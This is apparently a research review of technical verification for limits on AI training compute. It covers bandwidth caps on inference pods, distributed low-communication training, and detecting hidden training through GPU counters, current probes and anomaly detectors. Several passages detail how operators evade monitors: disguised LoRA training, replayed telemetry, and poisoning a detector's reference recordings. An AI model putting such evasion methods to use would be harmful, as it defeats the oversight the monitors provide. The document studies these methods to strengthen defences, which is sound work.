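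Under the design, the operator regroups all its machines into pods just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. The reference pod is one Nvidia rack with 72 GB200 chips and 13.5 TB of fast memory, which can serve a model of 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate of Claude Fable's size. A traffic shaper, a device that limits the data rate, holds each pod to 1 gigabit per second (1 Gbps, or 125 MB per second) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Routers designed jointly by the operator and the verifier send every request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods cannot contact one another directly, so the operator cannot reliably deliver data to a particular pod. The pods run only inference, and web searches and code execution happen outside them. The shaper measures only the amount of data, so the verifier sees neither the weights nor the requests.

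Lucid set the cap by estimating the traffic of the busiest legitimate pod. One pod can read at most about 450,000 prompt tokens per second. As text, that is 1.8 MB per second, or 5 to 6 MB per second with encryption and formatting. A heavy load of images could raise it to 30 to 60 MB per second. The cap is 125 MB per second, so honest operators should hardly notice it.

The pod's limited memory is the main protection against training. Lucid considers a secret attempt to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size the pod can serve. Storing the parameters, gradients and optimiser state would take 8 bytes per parameter with memory-saving methods and 16 with conventional ones, or 480 to 960 TB in all. One training copy would fill the fast memory of 36 to 71 pods, and activations for every token would have to cross the capped links between them. If the pods' slower memory is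 also used, 16 pods are enough, and Lucid bases its lower bound on this case.

The slowdown compared with the same chips on an unrestricted network is then at least

*τ* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

Here *τ* is the number of tokens per second that each pod would process without the cap, and *S* the number of pods that hold one copy. Each token crosses 2(*S* − 1) boundaries, once forward and once backward, with *b* bytes each time. The cap is *β*, and *f* is the share of pods that can use a given delivery, since random routing wastes the rest. With Lucid's values and activations compressed fourfold, this gives

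12,000 × 30 × 8,192 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 377.

Lucid rounds this down to a minimum of 350 times more chips or time, and its central estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 times more. An unrestricted run of this size would occupy about 440 pods for three months. Under the cap, 10,000 pods (720,000 chips) would need around four years.

The bound of 377 falls to about 140 if two unproven techniques work, and to about 25 if the operator can decide which pods share a router. Auditors would therefore have to assign pods to routers and reshuffle them regularly. The assumed fourfold compression may also be too low. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training an 800-million-parameter model across eight A100s linked at only 300 megabits per second (Mbps). Without compression, training was more than 20 times slower than on a 100 Gbps network. With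 compression, it was almost as fast, so the compression must have reduced traffic by far more than a factor of four. That traffic came from dividing long texts, rather than layers, among chips, and the model was tiny compared with one of 60 trillion parameters. But if the larger model allowed twentyfold compression, the bound would fall to 75.

### What each cap stops

The time needed to pass one 1.34 TB set of gradients in one direction gives a common scale for the caps.

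| Cap | Chips behind it | Cap per chip | Time for one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 128 H100s | 1 KB/s | 124 days |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 2 A100s | 0.5 MB/s | 15.5 days |
| 125 MB/s, or 1 Gbps (Lucid) | 72 GB200s | 1.7 MB/s | 3 hours |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their limit for a small two-node test. Their estimate for a 72-chip serving pod, 1.4 MB per second, exceeds that limit, so a cap has to specify the pod size it applies to.

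All three caps would stop ordinary training across pods. With one exchange per ten-second step, even a three-hour wait for each exchange would slow training about a thousandfold. The differences between the caps matter once copies exchange updates rarely, and then the outcome depends mainly on whether a whole training copy fits inside one pod.

At 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, a pod's 13.5 TB of fast memory is enough to train a model of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters, leaving aside working memory. The heavy traffic between such a model's layers never reaches the capped link. Lucid says that its bounds cover only models larger than those the pods can serve, and that its design does not address training within a single pod. A 1 Gbps cap might therefore support a rule against models much larger than today's, but it would do little to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

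Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that Marin 535B, an open model led from Stanford, was planned to train on 11 racks of the same type as Lucid's reference pod, using 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months. At that pace, one rack would reach the draft agreement's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about a year without sending any gradients across its boundary. At the higher speed that Lucid assumes for its pods, it would take 40 days. Older chips are less of a concern, since a pod of 72 A100s at 40% utilisation would need three and a half years.

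### Training that communicates rarely

In low-communication training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps. The groups then exchange the total change in their parameters since the last exchange, average these changes and continue from the result. DiLoCo is the best-known method of this kind. The groups exchange updates less often and also compress each update, so the two savings multiply. The copies diverge between exchanges, which makes the final model somewhat worse than one trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

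Scher and Thiergart summarise the early experiments. DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model with 500 steps between exchanges. At 1.1 billion parameters, another group's results were slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500. Later runs were much larger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that INTELLECT-1, with about 10 billion parameters, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

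The largest completed training run over the internet is Covenant-72B, from March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and its training used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft agreement's limit. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Clark's *ImportAI 449* compares the result to a model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024. 0G, a company that promotes its own training framework, DiLoCoX, cites a larger test, with 107 billion parameters, but contrasts it with Covenant's finished, downloadable model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a model more than ten times the size of Covenant-72B.

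Covenant compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. Suppose an operator achieved 150-fold compression on the 671-billion-parameter model, with one copy in each pod and an exchange after every 100 steps of 10 seconds. Each update would be about 9 GB and would have to arrive within 1,000 seconds, which requires about 9 MB per second. Lucid's cap allows nearly 14 times that, so it would hardly slow the run. A cap of 1 MB per second would slow the run about ninefold, and a cap of 125 KB per second about 72-fold.

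Nobody has shown that such compression works at this size, but the result matters for choosing a cap because training's bandwidth needs fall from 10^11 bytes per second to around 10^7, while serving's needs rise as faster hardware handles more tokens. With 500 steps between exchanges, training would need only 1.8 MB per second, close to the 1.4 MB per second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a busy serving pod, so traffic volume alone would no longer distinguish training from serving.

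A cap of about 90 KB per second would slow the 100-step version a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart think that compression could bring text tokens below one bit each, and at one bit a busy pod would need 90 KB per second. The cap could therefore just allow serving, but with no margin for encryption or images. Giving each pod less memory may be more practical, because a full training copy would no longer fit and the larger traffic between layers would have to cross the capped link. The verifier would first set each pod's memory, based on the smallest model the rule forbids, and then set the cap.

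A larger cluster also needs a larger slowdown. Without a cap, the reference cluster of 100,000 A100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 22 hours. If a cap slowed it a hundredfold, it would take 93 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cap that is adequate for the higher threshold can therefore be inadequate for the lower one.

Training methods also keep improving. *SPICE* (2026), a paper from November, reports better training under tight bandwidth limits when each copy of the model sends fewer numbers to more partners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that fixed sets will bring modest benefits in the near term, then quickly become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart thought training traffic was unlikely to fall to the level of token traffic, but they expected the limits to need revision.

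### Rahman's simulation of training on scattered chips

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines the related problem of a developer who trains a model over the internet on many small, undeclared sites. Each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the level at which the draft agreement would require registration. The standard connection is 100 Mbps, and a run may last about two years.

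The simulator starts with the computation the chips perform and multiplies it by several efficiency factors. Infrequent exchanges reduce the result by 2 to 10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data, which can leave as little as 15% of the effective computation. A separate adjustment applies when the sites lack the memory for a model large enough for the amount of data.

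In the simulation, a training run of 10^24 FLOP required two sites with hardware worth $1.6 million in total. A run of 10^25 FLOP required 34 sites and $31 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP required 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The model from the largest run would be only as good as one trained efficiently with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman also varied the bandwidth for the 10^25 FLOP run.

| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
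|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Sites much smaller than Lucid's pods could complete the run with little overhead at 1 Gbps, the cap Lucid proposes. The overhead rises steeply below 30 Mbps. The other two proposed caps, 8 Mbps from Sarbakysh and Moskvin and 1 Mbps from Scher and Thiergart, are lower than any bandwidth in the table.

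Rahman nevertheless considers bandwidth caps ineffective, because a government cannot find every small site among millions of broadband customers or slow everyone's internet connection. This objection is weak for a declared cluster, where the verifier knows where the chips are and can check the cables. But the costs are also less of a deterrent there, because the operator already owns the hardware. The 10 Mbps run uses about 49,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which a large cluster could supply. On a fast network at 40% utilisation, those chips would need about three days for 10^25 FLOP. The simulated cap stretches this to about two years, so the run is still possible, but the verifier has much more time to notice it.

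The larger results are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, which appeared after the first version of the simulator, did better than several of the simulator's assumptions, so Rahman raised the default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. For very large runs that split a model across sites, cautious assumptions would lower the quality-adjusted computation by about half. According to Rahman, the finding that such runs can pass existing thresholds is robust, but the exact costs above 10^26 FLOP are not.

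The study also supports restricting memory. Rahman proposes requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, whatever its computing speed. In the simulation, this reduced the largest model a site could hold from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters and raised the cost of a 10^25 run by roughly half.

### What the operator gives up

The most obvious difficulty is loading a model, because Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at 125 KB per second. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch, in view of the verifier's cameras, that occasionally opens a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. Even at 1 Gbps, a 6 TB model takes 13 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the operator is allowed to load them. The fast connection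 could be limited to traffic into the pod, which is all that loading requires, while training also needs traffic out. Even with a two-way connection, copies that exchanged updates every 48 hours would train for about 17,000 ten-second steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the early DiLoCo experiments.

Serving a very large model can require many chips at once. *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* (Owen, 2026) describes how the chip maker Cerebras spreads a model of about 3 trillion parameters over many wafer-sized chips, which pass intermediate results along a chain. A bandwidth cap around each chip would make this service unworkable, so the capped boundary has to enclose the whole group. But a larger group can also train a larger model without sending data across the boundary. Each increase in the size of the models an operator may serve therefore weakens the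 restriction on training.

Random routing also adds computation. Normally, a pod that has just answered a user can keep the conversation in memory and process only the next message. Under Lucid's design, the next message usually goes to a different pod, which has to process the entire conversation again. AI agents that use tools would be affected most, because the result of each search or program comes back as a new request. If an agent made 50 tool calls, pods would process its growing history about 50 times. Lucid's bandwidth estimate allows for the extra traffic, but the company says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

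Lucid considers the inference-only rule the greatest burden on developers. Plain text generation would need modest changes, but debugging, fine-tuning and research with custom code would become much harder or have to move elsewhere. Permitted training that needs several pods would require chips outside the capped area, and the verifier would have to monitor those by other means.

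## Experiments on single chips: recognising training from power and telemetry

A bandwidth cap cannot stop a pod from training a model that fits inside it. To detect such training, a verifier has to find out what the pod's chips are doing. Several researchers have tested whether power readings and similar signals reveal this, mostly with classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort readings into categories.

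Scher and Thiergart discuss classifiers of this kind, and Kimpson describes the steps. The verifier runs permitted and prohibited workloads on its own chips and labels each recording as training, inference or other work. The examples should include training disguised in every way the verifier can anticipate. Software summarises every few seconds of a recording as features, such as average power, how much power varies and how regularly a pattern repeats. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the categories, and the verifier applies the fitted classifier to readings from the operator's chips.

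Kimpson points out two weaknesses of the classifier. It has to work on chips other than those it was fitted to, and its examples cover only the disguises the verifier thought of. The two main studies therefore test their classifiers on chips, models or disguises left out of the examples. Checking the chips against recordings of their declared work avoids both weaknesses but has others.

### Nine built-in counters, read once a second

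Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide through the company's management library, NVML. They recorded nine counters once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. None of these contains code, data or weights. Reading them does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling method they cite increases running time by 1,200 to 5,300%.

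They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 were idle periods or other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They calculated 166 features from each window of readings. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the results of several hundred decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

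The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows from held-out runs. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. It did almost as well on five-second windows.

Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler rule that recognised training by its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. The rule failed because 101 of the 286 configurations that were not training fell within the range typical of training. Prefill, the first phase of inference, could match training almost exactly. The classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

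The classifier also worked on chip models it had not been fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari held out each of nine models in turn, fitting the classifier to the other eight. Accuracy on the held-out model was above 99% for the B200 and 100% for the rest. Many of the same programs ran on several models, so this tested the classifier on unfamiliar chips more than on unfamiliar programs. A classifier fitted to a single data-centre chip scored above 90% on other data-centre chips, but one fitted to a consumer chip often scored below 50% on them.

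A smaller experiment on one chip, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, supports the idea that language-model training has a recognisable rhythm. The researchers fitted a model only to power readings from training Llama language models. On this model's measure, training runs of Qwen, another language-model family, were similar to Llama's, while inference and the training of an image model were clearly different. BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary.

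### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training, tested them against the existing classifier and refitted it with the new examples. The 20 families of disguise included changing how hard the chip worked, imitating other programs and mixing training with inference.

Some disguises almost completely evaded a classifier that had seen only ordinary work. Once retrained on examples of the disguises, the classifier caught every kind it had seen. A more informative test left one family of disguises out of the retraining at a time and measured how often the classifier detected it. Detection averaged 95.2% for the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, though one of the simplest, from the first round, was detected only 59% of the time. The four families that spread training over several chips were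 the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or more. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to communication between the chips, although none of their nine counters directly measures traffic on the fast links that connect them.

In the last round, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier, whose detection rate fell as low as 6%. Refitting the classifier with other disguises from the same round raised detection to 87% for full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters, and to 43% for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

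Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, but it might be normal between rival states. Baker and colleagues suggest making the designs of monitoring devices open-source and having all parties vet them, so that nobody can hide espionage functions in the devices. If the same applied to the classifier, the operator could study it from the start. The operator would also be the last to adapt. In the experiment, the classifier recovered because its designers received examples of each successful disguise, which an operator who wasn't caught would never supply.

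Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless think that the defender has a structural advantage, because training needs about three times as much computation as inference on the same number of tokens. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time but cannot avoid it. The argument is weaker in a low-access setting, where the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, because inference on three times as many tokens would use roughly as much energy as training.

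### Forged readings

Everything so far assumes that the counter readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever has full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. Even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use. An operator could also record the telemetry of permitted inference and replay it during a hidden training run. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that improving the classifier cannot help against this, because the replayed readings really did come from inference.

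Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results depend on tamper-resistant read-out and trustworthy monitoring software, which do not yet exist, according to Kimpson and colleagues. They also call for every reading to be signed with a key held in hardware, with a safeguard against replaying old readings.

These requirements again raise the problem of trusting security features in the operator's own chips. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia explicitly says its confidential-computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. This is less of a problem for a cloud company checking customers who rent its chips. The customers control the programs but not the host machine, so the company can read the counters itself.

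Monfared and colleagues propose a test that does not need trusted counters. The verifier sends the chip a calculation with fresh random inputs and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late. The test uses some of the chip's capacity and power. They say it can indicate that the chip is in use but cannot prove what the chip was doing.

An independent meter can expose some deception too. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the graphics chip's own power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary work, the wall reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the chip reported. Several disguises, however, made the computer's main processor work so hard that the parts outside the graphics chip drew 180 to 230 watts, which the chip's counters did not register. Those parts drew only 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and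 scientific work.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp took all their readings from outside the chip. They placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the auxiliary power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second.

Of their 930 ordinary recordings, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times in each of three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. A random forest first separated AI from other work and then training from inference, using 30 features that did not depend on the absolute strength of the signal. On models left out of its training data, it chose the correct category (training, inference or non-AI) 97% of the time. Always guessing "training"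 would have been right 55% of the time.

The optimiser update makes training especially recognisable. During the forward and backward passes, large multiplications keep the arithmetic units busy and the current stays fairly even. During the update, the chip reads and rewrites a large amount of stored data for every parameter it is training but does little arithmetic, so the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory and the current briefly drops. The drop also has a characteristic mix of low frequencies, which helps distinguish it from an idle moment. Inference has no such step because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

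Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training, using four methods of disguise on each of the 17 models. The table gives 95% intervals for the share of these recordings that the classifier recognised as training. The intervals reflect the variation between models.

| Work on the chip | Classifier fitted to ordinary work only | Classifier also fitted to the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
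| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% |
| Altered optimiser update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA changes few parameters, so its update is short and barely affects features calculated over five seconds. The added rule searches the recording for a single deep drop in current with the right frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that it flagged none of the ordinary inference or non-AI recordings used for calibration. On other recordings, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points in one setting and 2.5 in another. They designed the rule for the same disguise they tested it on, so the figure of at least 98% is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new disguise aimed at the rule itself.

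Disguised training processed 28 to 69% fewer tokens per second than ordinary full fine-tuning on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report throughput. If the same losses applied to the reference cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take between about 130 and 300 days instead of 93. A run of 10^24 FLOP would still take only one to three days. The disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, which normally adapts an existing model, so it is of limited use for pre-training. It matters more for a rule such as the draft agreement's limit on further training.

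### Would the classifier work on someone else's inference?

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill-style forward passes, which generate no text. A serving cluster spends much of its time on decode, the stage that generates text, where the chip often waits for memory, as it does during an optimiser update in training.

Kimpson rebuilt their classifier from the published recordings, at a lower sampling rate, and applied it to new recordings from an H200 running a much smaller model. Neither version of the classifier flagged any decode as training. The version fitted to disguises flagged every window of permitted prefill, while the version fitted only to ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The rebuilt classifier was also somewhat less accurate on the original recordings, at 91%, and the two sets of equipment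 filtered the signal differently, which may explain part of the failure. A verifier would face such differences too, and Kimpson found nothing in either version that would have warned of the failure.

### Counters or probe

| | Built-in counters | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the reading | The operator, unless secure hardware protects the counters | The verifier, as long as nobody tampers with the probe |
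| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| Signals | Nine | One |
| Intrusion | Slow readings leave the verifier's side of the chip unused | Equipment on site, and a signal that might reveal secrets |
| Main cost | New security features | A probe and recorder for each chip |

The fast probe can detect a single optimiser update, which may disappear in slower readings. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on power measurement, reports that the software for reading built-in sensors typically returns averages at low sampling rates. But a verifier may not need the probe's full speed. Almost all of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still 95% accurate at about 38,000 readings a second. At two bytes per reading, the lower rate reduces the data from 20 MB to 76 KB per second for each chip.

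A slower probe might also be easier for an operator to accept, because it might capture less sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, as well as users' text. They did not test how much of this information remains at lower speeds. Until someone does, an operator has reason to insist that the recordings stay in the building.

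Installing the probes could be a bigger obstacle than their price. Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring might need one sensor per chip, which would mean 100,000 sensors for the reference cluster. Measuring each chip's power separately may also require changes to the server design. One sensor per rack would be much simpler but less precise.

### A 3% false-alarm rate on 100,000 chips

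Suppose every chip in the reference cluster is only serving users, and the monitor has the false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, 3.06% per 30-second window. The monitor would then wrongly flag about 3,060 chips at any moment and produce about 8.8 million false flags a day.

Suppose that 1,000 of the chips, or 1% of the cluster, are secretly training. They would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 93 days. With a detection rate of 98.9%, the monitor flags 989 of them, along with about 3,030 chips that are not training, so only one in four flagged chips is training. If disguising the training lowers the detection rate to 43%, that share falls to one in eight.

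Watching a chip for longer helps if the errors in different windows are independent. An hour contains 120 windows, and the monitor would flag about four of them on a chip that does no training and nearly all of them on a chip that trains without a break. If the verifier acted only when more than half of the windows were flagged, false alarms would practically disappear.

The errors are probably not independent. Kimpson's result with prefill shows that a classifier can mistake one kind of permitted work for training every time. If the 3% consists of such cases, the same roughly 3,000 chips stay flagged for as long as they do that work, and observing them for longer doesn't clear them.

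The verifier could instead watch the total number of flags, which the hidden run would raise from about 3,060 to 4,020. But it would then have to know the honest rate very precisely, because a change in user requests that raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 4% would have the same effect as the hidden run.

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous findings like these, starting with a request for clarification, then focused investigations, more intrusive checks in a narrow area, and temporary pauses of a cluster. They consider classification useful but too coarse to show on its own that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.

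### Larger clusters, other chips and better-resourced operators

Small teams designed all of these disguises. Rahman and Tajdari worked within PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test an operator who writes custom low-level code for the chip. A state with months to prepare could write such code and test its methods on its own copy of the monitoring equipment. The measured detection rates therefore apply only to the disguises tested, and the rates against such a state could be lower.

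The two main studies tested only Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon chips as untested. *Minos* (2026) found that different workloads on an AMD MI300X also have distinct power patterns, and grouped the workloads by how often and how far their power exceeded the chip's rated limit. That study aimed to manage power and performance, so nobody was trying to disguise the workloads.

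The experiments were also small compared with frontier training. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, trained models of up to 70 billion parameters and did not include inference for many simultaneous users. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip. Neither study recorded a pre-training run across many servers, which is what a compute threshold is mainly meant to catch.

A probe on a supply shared by several chips measures the sum of their currents. Chips that train in step would update their parameters at about the same time, so the drops might reinforce one another. A single chip training among many that serve users might be undetectable in the total. Kimpson, whose recordings also came from one chip, lists a shared probe among the things still to test. The uncertainty is greater for a meter on a whole rack or facility.

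## Experiments on single chips: checking that only declared work runs

A verifier could record readings of the operator's declared work and flag any later reading that departs from them. Unlike a classifier, this monitor doesn't require examples of cheating. It is also harder to evade, because hidden training has to resemble the specific declared work rather than merely look unlike training.

Scher and Thiergart proposed this check in 2024. An inspector with temporary access to the code watches the operator's chips run an approved workload, such as inference on a named model, while a sensor records their power draw as the workload's signature. Afterward, the verifier sees no code and only checks that the power draw stays close to the signature. Scher and Thiergart thought the check could be ready in under two years, partly because earlier studies had identified programs on supercomputers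 by their power draw, although nobody in those studies was trying to hide what they were running.

They left several questions open: which signal to measure, how finely to define a workload, whether signatures are distinctive enough and stay stable, how often inspectors should follow up alarms, and how inspectors can see enough code without learning secrets. Kimpson studied most of these questions on one chip, having found no earlier test that used off-chip sensors.

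### Learning what declared work looks like

Kimpson attached a current probe to the auxiliary power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. All the AI workloads used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of decode, prefill and idling. The undeclared work included ordinary training, five kinds of disguised training and some non-AI programs.

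Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, none of which depended on the absolute strength of the current. Kimpson then fitted an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data points. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, describe how it works. The algorithm takes a random sample of windows, picks one feature at random and splits the sample at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way until each window is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits. The forest repeats this with many trees (500 in Kimpson's case) and gives each window the score

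*s* = 2^(−*h* / *c*)

where *h* is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and *c* is a reference length that depends only on the sample size. For the usual sample of 256 windows, *c* is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits to isolate therefore scores 0.5, and more unusual windows score higher.

Kimpson fitted the forest only to 680 windows of declared work. The threshold was set using another 340 windows of decode and idling, recorded on a different day. It was the score that 5% of these 340 windows exceeded, which was 0.629, or about 6.9 splits. A forest usually gives lower scores to the windows it was fitted to than to new ones, so a threshold based on the same windows could be too low. Together, the two sets of recordings form the reference.

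### Results with a complete reference

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the check continuously on the test day's recordings, with a new window starting every second. The monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The recordings contained 188 complete episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, but an alarm was already on when 47 began. For the other 141, the median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

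Most of those 8.8 hours were idle. The test day had less than half an hour of decode and no prefill. No false alarms occurred during decode, but with so little data the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour (the 95% upper bound). Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large cluster. At that rate, inspectors would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day if each of the reference cluster's 100,000 chips had its own monitor.

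For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to recordings from the same chip, including examples of training. The classifier also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms during the half hour of decode. On windows from a disguise not included in those examples, it was almost as good as the declared-work check, though it caught only 76% of one run. The declared-work check therefore performed slightly better, but its main advantage is that it needs no examples of training.

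The margin was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared ones between 0.66 and 0.71. In the hardest disguised run, the lowest window score was 0.658, slightly above the threshold. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this check. Kimpson also did not test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier missed most often.

### Loud and silent failures

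The check depends on its reference, and Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | An alarm was already on at the start of 164 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | None |

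In the second row, inspectors have recorded only decode, so the monitor flags idling as undeclared work. The alarm is almost always on, which makes it useless for catching cheating, but the verifier can see that something is wrong. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. Similarly, when the reference left out only prefill, the check flagged every prefill window.

The third row shows a silent failure. The forest was fitted without recordings of idling, so it gives idle windows high scores. The threshold recordings do include idling, which raises the threshold to 0.786, and hidden training scores below that and goes undetected. Inspectors could cause this without anyone cheating, by leaving a workload out of one set of recordings but not the other.

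An operator could also corrupt the reference by training while the verifier records it. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5% of them, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. Adding 18 training windows (90 seconds) to the 340 honest ones (about half an hour) reduced detection of the hardest disguised run to zero. When the threshold was set so that only 1% of the windows exceeded it, four training windows were enough to do the same.

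If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest learns to treat training as declared work. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor missed every window of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all LoRA training. It missed the hardest disguised run completely only when training made up 60% of the recordings.

Contaminated reference data cause similar problems outside AI monitoring. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied this on nine datasets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. Outliers in the data used to set a threshold usually push it up, so the detector raises fewer false alarms than intended but also misses more real outliers. An unusually low false-alarm rate does not by itself show that a monitor has stopped working. Kimpson's working monitor also flagged far fewer than 5% of declared windows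 on the test day, because the idle recordings had raised its threshold somewhat. Neither that monitor nor the one in the table's third row raised any alarm during declared decode, so a verifier who sees no alarms cannot tell from that alone whether the operator is honest or the monitor can no longer detect anything.

### How to check a quiet monitor

The first safeguard is to witness the recordings, so that the operator cannot train while the verifier collects the reference. The verifier can then check the recordings used to set the threshold for contamination. Bashari and colleagues recommend examining the highest-scoring samples and removing only confirmed outliers, because discarding every suspicious sample would also remove legitimate ones and cause more false alarms. In Kimpson's experiment, the 18 training windows would have been among the highest-scoring, so a check of the top 20 or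 30 would probably have found most of them. This method is less useful for the recordings used to fit the forest, because any training in them lowers the scores the forest gives to training. It also can't fix the failure in the table's third row, where the high-scoring windows are declared work.

The recordings should cover several sessions. A reference that Kimpson fitted to about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days. The full reference, which used several runs, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows recorded over five days, and each of these was the first window of a run. Idling varied more, and the check flagged 9% of idle windows recorded on one day and 0.1% of those from the day before.

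A verifier can also test the monitor by leaving some declared work out of the reference and checking that the monitor flags it. In the third row of the table, prefill was missing from both sets of recordings, but the monitor flagged none of it because the threshold was too high. Testing with prefill would have exposed this failure without any examples of training.

The most direct test is a positive control, in which the verifier runs known training on the chip and checks that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training and the one in the third row flagged 0.17%, so one control run would be enough to tell them apart.

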